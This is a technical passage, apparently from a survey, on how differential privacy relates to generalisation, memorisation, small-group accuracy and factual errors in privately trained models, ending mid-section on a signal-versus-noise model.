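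The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, the shape of the loss, the length of training or whether the labels are correct. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training requires smooth losses and shrinking step sizes. In private training the guarantee comes from the added noise, so at a given ε it is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for one with a thousand.

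The number of examples doesn't appear in the guarantee either, so for a fixed ε more data does not improve it. Extra data helps indirectly, because the noise in DP-SGD matters less in a larger batch, which makes a smaller ε practical.

Researchers still rely on the argument. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), which studies training where some participants may send corrupted updates, proves the older version as a lemma. It notes that privacy strong enough for the lemma to matter may be impractical. It uses the smallest limit from among the trivial limit, the limit from privacy and a limit from analysing the optimiser.

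### Origins in stability theory and adaptive data analysis

Stability arguments are older than differential privacy. Statisticians were using them by 1979, and Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed them into a general theory of learning algorithms in their 2002 paper *Stability and Generalization*. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) pointed out that, under earlier definitions of stability, further processing of a stable result can destroy its stability, and several stable procedures run in sequence can be unstable as a whole. Differential privacy avoids both problems because it restricts the probability of every outcome.

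They were interested in false discoveries in science. Analysts typically use one result to decide what to test next on the same data, which can lead to overfitting. In competitions on the website Kaggle, for example, entrants submit models repeatedly and see each one's score on a fixed test set. When the organisers score the final entries on fresh data, they often find that entrants have overfitted the test set. Training a neural network has much the same structure, since each gradient is computed from the data using weights that depend on earlier gradients.

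Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) show in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* how much data an analyst needs when each question depends on earlier answers. To estimate k averages, each correct to within α, about log(k)/α² examples are enough if the analyst fixes the questions in advance. If each question depends on earlier answers and the answers are exact averages over the data, the analyst needs about k/α². Adding noise to each answer reduces this to about √k/α². For 10,000 questions and α = 0.1, the three figures are roughly 900, a million and 10,000 examples, leaving out constants and minor factors. Noisy answers thus end up closer to the population averages, because exact answers let the analyst home in on chance features of the sample.

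The simple link between privacy and the average gap was already folklore among specialists. Bassily and colleagues credit the idea to Frank McSherry and date it to 2008 or earlier.

### Guarantees for a single training run

The swapping argument limits the gap on average over many training sets, but an engineer usually has one training set and one model, whose gap can be much larger than the average. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial learning method whose classifiers are always wrong on about half of all new examples. Its training error is 0% in half of its runs and 100% in the rest, so its average gap is zero even though every run has a gap of about 50 points.

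Dwork and colleagues solved this problem for private algorithms. They proved that under pure privacy (δ = 0), if ε ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/β)/τ², the generalisation gap exceeds τ with probability at most β. For example, ε = 0.05 and about 5,300 examples are enough to keep the gap within 10 points with 95% confidence.

The proof bounds high powers of the training average. The k-th power is an average of products over groups of k examples. Replacing all k examples with fresh ones changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^(kε), so on average the powers can't be much larger on the training data than on new data. A random quantity whose high powers are bounded on average is rarely far from its mean.

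The version for δ above zero required much stricter conditions for the same 10-point gap, with ε = 0.025, about 21,000 examples and a δ of roughly 10⁻⁸⁸.

Bassily and colleagues removed the need for such a tiny δ. Their theorem concerns a private algorithm that also answers questions about its data, such as what a model's error is. If the algorithm is (α/64, αβ/32)-private and its answers are within α/8 of the sample values except with probability αβ/16, then the answers are within α of the true population values except with probability β. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, δ can be as large as 0.00016, but the constants in the proof require ε to be at most 0.0016. For a classifier, the answer is its training error with a little noise added. With 50,000 examples, one record changes the error rate by 0.002 percentage points, so the noise can be small.

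Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor with access to the true population. For β = 0.05, the monitor runs the whole procedure on 20 separate datasets and picks the run with the largest error. If each run had a 5% chance of a large error, the monitor would find one about 64% of the time, so its average error would be large. But each record affects only one of the 20 runs, and picking the worst run is further processing of their outputs, so the monitor is as private as a single run. A version of the swapping argument then limits its average gap to e^ε − 1 + 20δ. This is a contradiction, so a single run can't have a 5% chance of a large error. The argument works because adding runs increases the δ term but not ε.

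These theorems had little effect on practice at first. According to *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019), they gave stronger guarantees than splitting the data into fresh portions only when the dataset was enormous. The paper's own proof uses a different thought experiment and gives much better constants.

Suppose that, after the algorithm publishes its answers, someone replaces the dataset with one drawn from all the datasets that could have led to those answers, each weighted by its probability given the answers. The pair of dataset and answers has the same distribution as before, so answers that reliably matched the old dataset must also match the replacement. Because the answers were fixed before the replacement was drawn, they must be close to the average over all the possible datasets. Under differential privacy, seeing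 the answers changes the probability that a given record was in the dataset by at most a factor of about e^ε, so that average is within about e^ε − 1 of the true population value.

In the resulting theorem, a private algorithm gives answers that are within α of the sample values except with probability β. Its error on the population then exceeds

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

with probability at most β/c + δ/d, for any positive c and d. If β and δ are both 0.0001 and c and d are both 0.01, the last two terms add 3 points and the failure probability is 2%. With α = 0.01, an ε of about 0.058 then keeps the total error within 10 points. That is more than 30 times the ε that the monitor argument allows, though still far below the values up to 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues treat as reasonable.

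The theorems for approximate privacy are narrower than those for pure privacy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that under pure privacy, a later analysis keeps its statistical guarantees even if it is not itself private. For δ above zero, strong results existed at the time only for algorithms that output a function with a bounded range, such as a classifier's error.

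Lampert and colleagues have since worked out explicit limits for approximate and Rényi privacy using max-information, which measures how much likelier any combination of model and training set is than it would be if the model had come from separate data. They also proved that (ε, δ)-privacy alone does not guarantee any finite limit on max-information if the allowed failure probability is below nδ. For n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.00001, that threshold is 50%. A general guarantee of this kind therefore needs a smaller δ, or more information about the algorithm than its ε and δ.

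### Distributional generalisation

The swapping argument works for any score between 0 and 1, and Kulynych and colleagues built their study on this fact. A training method satisfies γ-distributional generalisation if, for every such score, the average on training examples is within γ of the average on new examples. The score could be the error on one group of people, the error on deliberately distorted images, or the change in a prediction when a person's recorded sex changes. They call this property "what you see is what you get" because a fault that appears at test time must also appear during training, where an engineer can notice it and try to fix it.

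The guarantee also covers small groups. If the swap replaces one member of a group with another, the limit on the group's error is the same as for the whole population, on average over training sets that contain at least one member of the group. If the swap isn't restricted to the group, the guarantee weakens as the group shrinks, because a rare group contributes little to any overall average.

They tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to tell whether a person was blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, the group the networks classified least accurately. The usual remedy for such an imbalance is importance sampling, which draws examples from rare groups more often during training. The table gives accuracy after 50 passes over the data without other safeguards against overfitting.

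| Training method | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | Gap in points | Other men, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 99% | 42% | 57 | 100% |
| SGD with importance sampling | 100% | 38% | 62 | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% | 12 | 100% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 96% | 85% | 11 | 92% |

The ordinary network already classified almost every blond man in its training set correctly, so importance sampling, which showed it those photographs more often, had little to correct. The private network did poorly on them in training. Importance sampling fixed this, and most of the improvement carried over to new photographs. Privacy alone did not help this group, since plain DP-SGD had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy than ordinary SGD but was less accurate on new photographs of blond men. The test set contained only 180 of them, so differences of a few percentage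 points mean little.

At values of ε between 2 and 12, importance sampling reduced the accuracy difference between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points on CelebA, but lowered overall test accuracy by about 8 points. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, overall accuracy fell a lot. Sampling a rare example more often weakens its privacy, and the privacy accounting has to assume the highest sampling rate for every example, so very small groups make the guarantee much weaker.

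Good results on the rare group did not require privacy either. A non-private network trained with weight decay, early stopping and more weight on rare groups in the loss reached 89.0% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, compared with 86.0% for DP-SGD with importance sampling. In separate tests, weight decay and shorter training also narrowed the gap on this group.

Kulynych and colleagues then kept the gradient noise but dropped the clipping, which gives up the privacy guarantee. They added this noise to three standard methods for protecting the worst-performing group and compared it with weight decay. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, noise raised the worst group's accuracy under importance sampling from 64.3% to 71.9%, above the best earlier result of 69.9%. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, noise raised another method's worst-group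 accuracy from 75.9% to 78.0%, equal to the best earlier result. But on iNaturalist, noise lowered that method's accuracy from 67.3% to 56.4%. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact ranking, because the groups used for tuning were small and accuracy on them differed from test accuracy by up to 5%.

They also added gradient noise to adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without noise was about 30 points higher on altered training images than on altered test images. Noise cut this gap to under 10 points at every level they tried. A small amount also raised accuracy on altered test images to about the level that early stopping achieves, but larger amounts lowered it.

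These last experiments are good evidence that noise prevents overfitting, but little evidence about the theorem, which does not apply without clipping. Even some of the nominally private runs in the group comparison used noise multipliers of 0.01 or less, far too little for a meaningful ε. The CelebA experiments that varied ε fit the theory better, because the gap for the worst group widened with ε, as the formula predicts.

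### Why a strongly private network cannot fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary network can fit random labels perfectly, so its training error doesn't show whether it has learned anything real. A strongly private network doesn't have this problem. If the labels of a ten-class dataset are random, any model trained on it will be right on 10% of new examples. By the swapping argument, a private model's expected accuracy on the training examples is at most e^ε times that, plus δ, or about 27% at ε = 1.

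When a picture is given a random label, a model can learn that label only from that one training example, because nothing else in the data predicts it. If the label had been "lorry" instead of "cat", a model that memorised it would answer "lorry". Under differential privacy, the model's answer cannot depend so heavily on one record.

Private training also avoids the objection that Zhang and colleagues raised against bounds that ignore the labels, because its gap between training and test error is small for both true and random labels. The training error is what differs, and it can be low only if the labels follow some pattern that many examples share. Bassily and colleagues summarise the general result as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it". This means that a bad model also has a high training error, so the engineer can see that it is bad without a separate test set.

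This protection depends on ε being small. Once e^ε is more than 10, the limit on training accuracy for ten-class random labels exceeds 100%. Even then, a private network's expected training error on random labels can't be zero. Expected test error is at most e^ε times expected training error plus δ, so zero training error would mean a test error of at most δ, but the test error on random labels is 90%.

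### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem guarantees only a small generalisation gap, which even a useless program can have. A program that always answers "cat" is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero, because its output doesn't depend on the data.

The guarantee requires the training examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the test examples, because the proof relies on a training example and its replacement being interchangeable. If a network is trained on daytime photographs and then used at night, its errors may rise sharply at any ε. Importance sampling can correct a known imbalance between groups, but it can't make up for conditions that are missing from the data.

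Duplicates are a subtler problem. If the same photograph appears ten times, removing its influence means changing ten records, and Dwork and colleagues' proof shows that k changes can shift probabilities by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.5, ten copies raise the permitted factor from 1.6 to 148. A network could then memorise the photograph even though its privacy guarantee is valid for each copy.

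For the same reason, the result depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a dataset has 50 photographs of each of 1,000 people, and the engineer trains with ε = 0.1 per photograph. On further photographs of the same 1,000 people, the expected gap is at most about 5 points. On photographs of strangers, the relevant swap replaces all 50 photographs of one person, and the guarantee for that swap can be as weak as ε = 5, which allows a gap of almost 99 points. An engineer who wants the model to generalise to strangers should treat each person as one record and add enough noise to hide all of that person's photographs.

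The privacy guarantee must also cover every use of the training data. If an engineer trains 50 private models and keeps the one with the highest training accuracy, that choice uses the data again, and neither the ε of a single model nor the resulting bound on the generalisation gap accounts for it.

The score must also have a fixed upper limit. Error rate has one, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can grow without limit when a model is confidently wrong. The simple bound therefore doesn't apply to the gap in cross-entropy unless the engineer caps the loss.

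### Why good generalisation does not imply privacy

Differential privacy implies generalisation, but an algorithm can generalise without being private. For example, the exact average income of 50,000 randomly chosen people will be close to the population average, so it generalises well. But publishing it isn't differentially private, because changing one person's income changes the average. The original figure, which was certain before the change, becomes impossible after it, and no finite ε allows that with a small δ. A deterministic algorithm can be private only if it always gives the same answer, which is why private algorithms need randomness.

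Even distributional generalisation does not guarantee privacy. A perfectly private training method could be modified to also publish the first record in its dataset. The person whose record came first would then have no privacy. But a randomly chosen training example has only a 1 in n chance of being that record, so the average gap between training and test examples on any score between 0 and 1 would still be at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

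Privacy must hold for every record and every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pathological datasets that would never arise in practice, whereas generalisation concerns an average record and typical datasets from one source.

Kulynych and colleagues point out that the largest generalisation gap over all bounded scores corresponds to how well an attacker can tell whether a given example was in the training set. This measure is also an average over records, so an attack that fails on most records can still succeed on a few. Large networks have plenty of room to memorise those few. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.65 million parameters and could store one complete training picture in fewer than 0.2% of them, with little effect on its test error.

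## The view that privacy costs accuracy because rare cases must be memorised

A model can memorise a few training examples and still generalise well, and some theorists argue that an accurate model often has to memorise. If they are right, private training keeps the gap between training and test error small partly by limiting memorisation that would have lowered the test error.

### Thresholds, an easy problem that privacy makes harder

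A threshold function gives one label to every number below some cut-off and another label to the rest. The learner has to estimate the cut-off from labelled examples. Without privacy, it can use the smallest training number that has the upper label. It then errs only on numbers between the true cut-off and its own, and 29 examples are enough to keep its error below 10% with 95% confidence, no matter how many possible numbers there are.

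This rule publishes one of its training examples, so it isn't private. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that every private rule needs more data as the number of possible inputs grows. Their theorem covers learners with ε = 0.1 and a small δ that keep their error below 1/16 with probability 15/16. These learners need a number of examples at least proportional to log* of the number of possible inputs, where log* is the number of times you must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. log* is 5 for the 4.3 billion numbers that fit in 32 bits, and still 5 for a number with 19,000 digits. But log* has no upper limit, so with infinitely many possible inputs no private learner succeeds, however much data it has.

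*Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives a private method that needs only about log* of the domain size in examples, up to smaller factors, so privacy adds few examples to what learning thresholds already requires. Pure privacy (δ = 0) requires a number of examples of the order of the logarithm itself, which for 32-bit numbers is 32 instead of 5, before constants.

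The proof by Alon and colleagues first finds a subset of inputs on which the learner behaves regularly. On this subset, the chance that the model gives an input the upper label depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below that input. For an accurate learner with m examples, this chance has to rise from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3 along the line, so it jumps by an amount of order 1/m at one of the examples. Moving that example moves the jump, so the jump reveals where the example is, but privacy requires the learner's output to be nearly the same wherever the example is. Ignoring smaller factors, only about 2^(m²) positions can satisfy both conditions, so m has to grow with the number of positions. The regular subset can be far smaller than the full set of inputs, which is why the proof only requires m to grow as log* of the total number of inputs.

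The guarantee on the gap still holds here, so a private learner with too few examples also gets many of its training examples wrong.

### The link to online learning

In online learning, the learner predicts the label of one example at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. If the correct rule is a cut-off somewhere among the numbers from 1 to 1,024, the adversary can ask about the middle number, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this with the half that remains, forcing ten mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner while some rule in the class still fits all the answers.

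Alon and colleagues proved that a class can be learned privately only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse, so the classes that can be learned privately are exactly those that can be learned online.

The reason is stability. If an online learner can make at most d mistakes and has made all of them, it must have found the right rule, because otherwise it could be forced to make another. Two runs on separate samples that both reach d mistakes therefore end with the same rule. Bun and colleagues extend this idea to runs with fewer mistakes to obtain a learner that returns one particular rule with noticeable probability on any fresh sample. They then run this learner on many separate samples, add noise to the count for each rule, and release the most frequent one. This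 is private because each example affects only one run.

In that first proof, the number of examples grew doubly exponentially with d. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced it to order d log d, which is still a lot for classes that are simple by ordinary standards. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, disproved several researchers' conjecture that the slight log* increase in examples needed for thresholds would be typical. They built classes with a VC dimension of 2 that an ordinary learner can learn from a fixed number of examples, but for which a private learner needs order L log L examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension.

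Their construction spreads the information a learner needs across a hidden sequence of m sources, where m is L − 2. Each source supplies about one in m training examples. An ordinary learner can use information from a single example, but a private learner can't reveal anything that only a few examples contain, so it needs roughly log m examples from every source.

These theorems require a learner to succeed on every possible distribution of data, and Stemmer and Tsfadia's classes are artificial. Thresholds are closer to practice because they are the one-dimensional version of half-spaces, which underlie neural networks. But Alon and colleagues point out that private methods can learn half-spaces if a wide margin separates the boundary from typical data. The results prove that privacy can greatly increase the amount of data needed, but they don't establish whether it does for photographs or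 text.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that in real data a category like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare. Their frequencies often roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common group is a hundredth as common as the first.

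In Feldman's basic model, a learner can't reliably predict a group's label before seeing an example from that group, but one example is enough. A dataset of n examples will contain some groups exactly once, and these lone examples are called singletons. If a singleton's group makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its label lowers test error by about 1/n. If the group is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, learning its label is useless. The learner can't tell which kind of group a singleton comes from. Since fitting a useless example does no harm in this model, the best policy is to fit every singleton.

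Feldman turns this into a formula:

test error ≥ lowest achievable test error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average population share of a group that appeared once in the sample. With 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law and n = 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. In a ten-class problem, the lowest achievable test error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

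The best learner in this example fits its training set perfectly, so its generalisation gap is about 15 points. Feldman proves that on long-tailed data with unpredictable labels, a learner must memorise to reach the lowest achievable test error. He defines the memorisation of a training example as the increase in the probability that the model labels it correctly when that example is included in training. Averaged over the dataset, memorisation equals the generalisation gap, apart from the negligible effect of training on one example fewer. A method with a small gap therefore memorises too little to reach the lowest test error on such data.

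To see how much privacy could reduce accuracy, suppose there are ten equally common classes, 10% of test cases belong to groups seen once in training, and nothing else in the data reveals those groups' labels. A model that memorises those single examples gets all of these cases right. A model that ignores them has to guess, gets a tenth of the cases right, and loses 9 percentage points of overall accuracy. A private model falls in between. With δ = 0, its accuracy on these cases is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 9), a slightly tighter limit than the e^ε/10 in Feldman's theorem.

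| ε | Highest possible accuracy on groups seen once | Least possible loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 23.2% | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 45.1% | 5.5 points |
| 4 | 85.8% | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.03 points |

The provable loss of accuracy therefore disappears at large ε, and so does the guarantee on the generalisation gap. At ε = 8, a model could memorise nearly every singleton and still satisfy the definition of privacy. If a private network loses accuracy on rare cases at that ε, the clipping and noise in its training method are the cause.

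Feldman's argument also applies to mislabelled examples. If a singleton's observed label is still the most likely one, the learner should fit it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. This gives a reason why ordinary networks fit obvious outliers and errors in their training data, which classical theory treats as a fault.

### Measuring what networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples takes millions of training runs. They instead trained 4,000 models each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, giving every model a random 70% of the training data, so that some models trained on any given example and the rest did not. The difference in accuracy between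 these two groups on that example estimates how far the network memorises it, and the difference on a test picture estimates the example's influence on that picture.

On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples, so the memorised examples contributed slightly more to accuracy than average.

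The theory also predicts that single training examples decide single test cases, and the evidence for this is stronger. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 888 test pictures, almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

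Some of this is an artefact of how people collected the pictures. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But more than 80% of the pairs had less influence than that, and most of those were similar-looking pictures from different sets. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, only 35 pairs qualified.

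The experiment measured the effect of leaving certain examples out, which differs from training on them with a method that can't memorise. A private network may still learn something from a rare picture if it resembles more common ones. However, Feldman and Zhang expect any technique that limits memorisation to lower accuracy, most of all on under-represented groups.

### When even irrelevant detail has to stay

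Feldman's theory is about memorising labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes problems in which an accurate model has to store nearly whole training examples, including parts irrelevant to the task.

In one learning problem, each example is a string of bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. Each cluster fixes the bits in some positions, and the other bits are random. Suppose strings have 1,000 bits, a cluster fixes 100 of them, and the training set has one string from that cluster. A new string from the cluster matches the stored one in about 550 positions, and an unrelated string matches it in about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. The learner can usually tell the two apart if it keeps the entire string. It can't keep only the 100 useful bits, because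 one example doesn't show which they are. If it drops half of the string at random, the difference shrinks from about three standard deviations to about two, and it makes more mistakes.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with close to the best achievable accuracy on such tasks must retain a constant fraction of the information in its training set. On a task modelled on next-word prediction, it must retain almost everything about a large subset of the examples. This holds for every algorithm and every kind of model. They conclude that successful learners must memorise the data most likely to be sensitive, namely unique examples from small groups, including their peculiarities.

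The proofs assume that clusters are independent of one another, which is a strong simplification for language or images, where a learner can often use other examples to work out which details matter. For example, a network trained on thousands of pictures of dogs can learn to ignore the colour of the carpet. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold as long as the learner can't tell useful details from useless ones.

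### Why DP-SGD hurts small groups most

The noise in DP-SGD can hide what a small group of examples contributes. In the run with σ = 4 for which Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26, each example enters about 100 of the 10,000 batches. With a clipping length of 4, it can contribute at most about 400 in any one direction, before scaling by the learning rate. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 16 per step, or 1,600 over all 10,000 steps, so a lone example can't stand out from it. Four examples that always push the same way can match one standard deviation, and forty can reach ten times that. Real gradients change direction and often shrink during training, so groups need more examples than this in practice.

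Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov documented the effect in 2019, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Feldman offered a quantitative explanation at the same time. The table gives his figures for a ten-class problem in which group sizes follow Zipf's law and the learner's memorisation score for any label is at most one half. This restriction reduces accuracy as much as protecting only the labels with differential privacy at ε ≈ 1.8.

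| Groups in the population | Training examples | Lowest achievable test error | Extra error from limiting memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset combines 50,000 examples from one population with 10,000 from another, each as varied as in the first two rows. The same limit on memorisation lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller population. A more varied population of equal size, as in the third row, also loses about twice as much accuracy.

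*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, supports this view, citing studies from 2020 to 2024 as evidence that differential privacy reduces fairness in statistical estimation, classifiers and language models. Feldman suggests giving different groups different privacy parameters if the gain in accuracy justifies the added privacy risk to the smaller group. Importance sampling, the remedy that Kulynych and colleagues tested, has a similar drawback.

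### False statements from private language models

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private training also makes language models less accurate on facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 on science and 124 on AI that did not exist before the cut-off. Each protected record was a passage of 512 tokens. They trained one version without privacy and two with DP-SGD, at ε = 16 and ε = 8, using a method that freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones.

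They then gave each model the titles of the new articles and had it write the text. A second language model split the output into individual claims and checked each against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims the article supports.

| Model | FactScore, AI articles | FactScore, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
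| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The private and non-private models differ by only 2.5 to 6 points, but fine-tuning without privacy gained only 4 to 5 points. On the AI articles, private training kept about a fifth of that gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The differences were statistically significant except in one of the two tests for ε = 16 on the AI articles. The settings also differed in batch size and number of passes over the data, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

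Five computer science students rated claims from 30 of the AI articles, half with high FactScores and half with low ones. Among the high-scoring articles, the truthfulness score fell from 0.51 for the non-private model to 0.43 at ε = 16, and the share of claims that the source supported fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Among the low-scoring articles, truthfulness was about the same for both models, but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about support, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

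The private models also repeated their mistakes. When prompted about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, both described it as a video game and gave consistent details about its enemies or its developer. The non-private model correctly described it as an AI model but got its purpose wrong.

To study training from scratch, the researchers tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained privately at ε = 2, on the same articles and on 250 older ones. They compared it with Google's non-private Gemma models and with GPT-2 XL, from 2019.

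| Model | Privacy | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | none | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | none | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | none | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | none | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did worse than every Gemma model on all three sets. None of those models matches it in both size and training data, so this comparison is looser than the one with GPT-J. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which was released before the articles were written.

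Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to flatter predictions. The private models spread the probability of the next word over more candidates, and on unfamiliar topics they also changed the order of the candidates, which made a wrong word more likely. The researchers reproduced the effect in a toy model that counts which word follows which, where adding noise to the counts steadily raised the share of false statements.

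They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it under private training. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating each between 1 and 60 times per pass over 15 passes. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. This is a harsh test, because the facts amount to only 580 records per pass and private training works much better with large datasets. Still, 60 repetitions per pass total 900, far more than most facts get in a real training corpus.

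The study is more direct evidence about memorisation than about ordinary test error. The prompts were titles of articles in the fine-tuning data, so a lower score partly means that the model recalled less of its training set, as privacy intends. But the models also made specific false claims about articles they had failed to learn, when they could have written something vague. Ramesh and colleagues expect that training models to express uncertainty or decline to answer could reduce this problem without removing it, but they did not test such methods.

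### Whether accuracy really requires memorisation

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores measure generalisation instead. It measures memorisation by how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training examples. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with the Feldman and Zhang scores. The paper also argues that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked.

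Random-label accuracy measures how much arbitrary information a network can store, while the Feldman and Zhang score measures whether the network would still get an example right if that example had been missing from the training set. Differential privacy limits how much the network can depend on any single example, so the Feldman and Zhang score is the relevant one for judging how much accuracy private training loses, even if "memorisation" is a poor name for what it measures.

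An older objection comes from Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who found in 2017 that some forms of regularisation make a network worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting its accuracy on true ones. They concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy, so they were still memorising. With the two methods that did stop short of a perfect fit, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

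A fairer criticism is that the proofs of necessity rely on stylised data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the theoretical results but says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than the original claim, arguing that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features, which would make them more valuable than Feldman's model assumes.

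The most practical reply is to collect more data so that rare cases become common, which is in line with what Ponomareva and colleagues expect of large datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds memorisation necessary in certain high-dimensional problems when only one training example is relevant to a prediction. Brown and colleagues find that the amount a model has to store about its sample falls gradually as the sample grows.

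Feldman's figures support the reply only if the variety of the data stays fixed. With 5,000 groups, going from 10,000 to 50,000 examples cuts the extra error from 3.5 points to 1.5. If the number of groups also grows fivefold, the extra error falls only to 3.1 points. More scans from the same hospital are closer to the first case because they mostly repeat known conditions, while more text from the internet keeps bringing in new people, places and events.

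A model can also learn rare cases from public data, which need no protection. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between their private and non-private versions of GPT-J on 250 Wikipedia articles from its original training data, so private fine-tuning did not damage what the model had already learned. Public data cover rare birds and obscure towns, but not a rare condition that appears only in the private records.

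## The view that private training can predict better than ordinary training

Feldman's argument for memorisation assumes that fitting a useless example does no harm. If memorising useless detail makes a network perform worse on new data, training that memorises less could reach a lower test error. For a similar reason, Khatri proposed DP-SGD as a remedy for overfitting. Wu (2019), in *P3SGD Patient Privacy Preserving SGD for Regularizing Deep CNNs*, tried a similar approach on clinical images, adding privacy noise to updates built from each patient's data. Shi and colleagues made the strongest theoretical case in the AAAI conference proceedings, published in March 2026.

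### A network that can learn a signal or memorise noise

In the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, each input has two patches. One holds the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other holds random Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, which uses nearly the same model, compares the signal to the wheel in a picture of a car and the noise to the background. The signal-to-noise ratio is

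SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d),

where d is the number of coordinates in a patch and σ_p is the standard deviation of the noise in each. It is roughly the length of the signal divided by the length of the noise patch.

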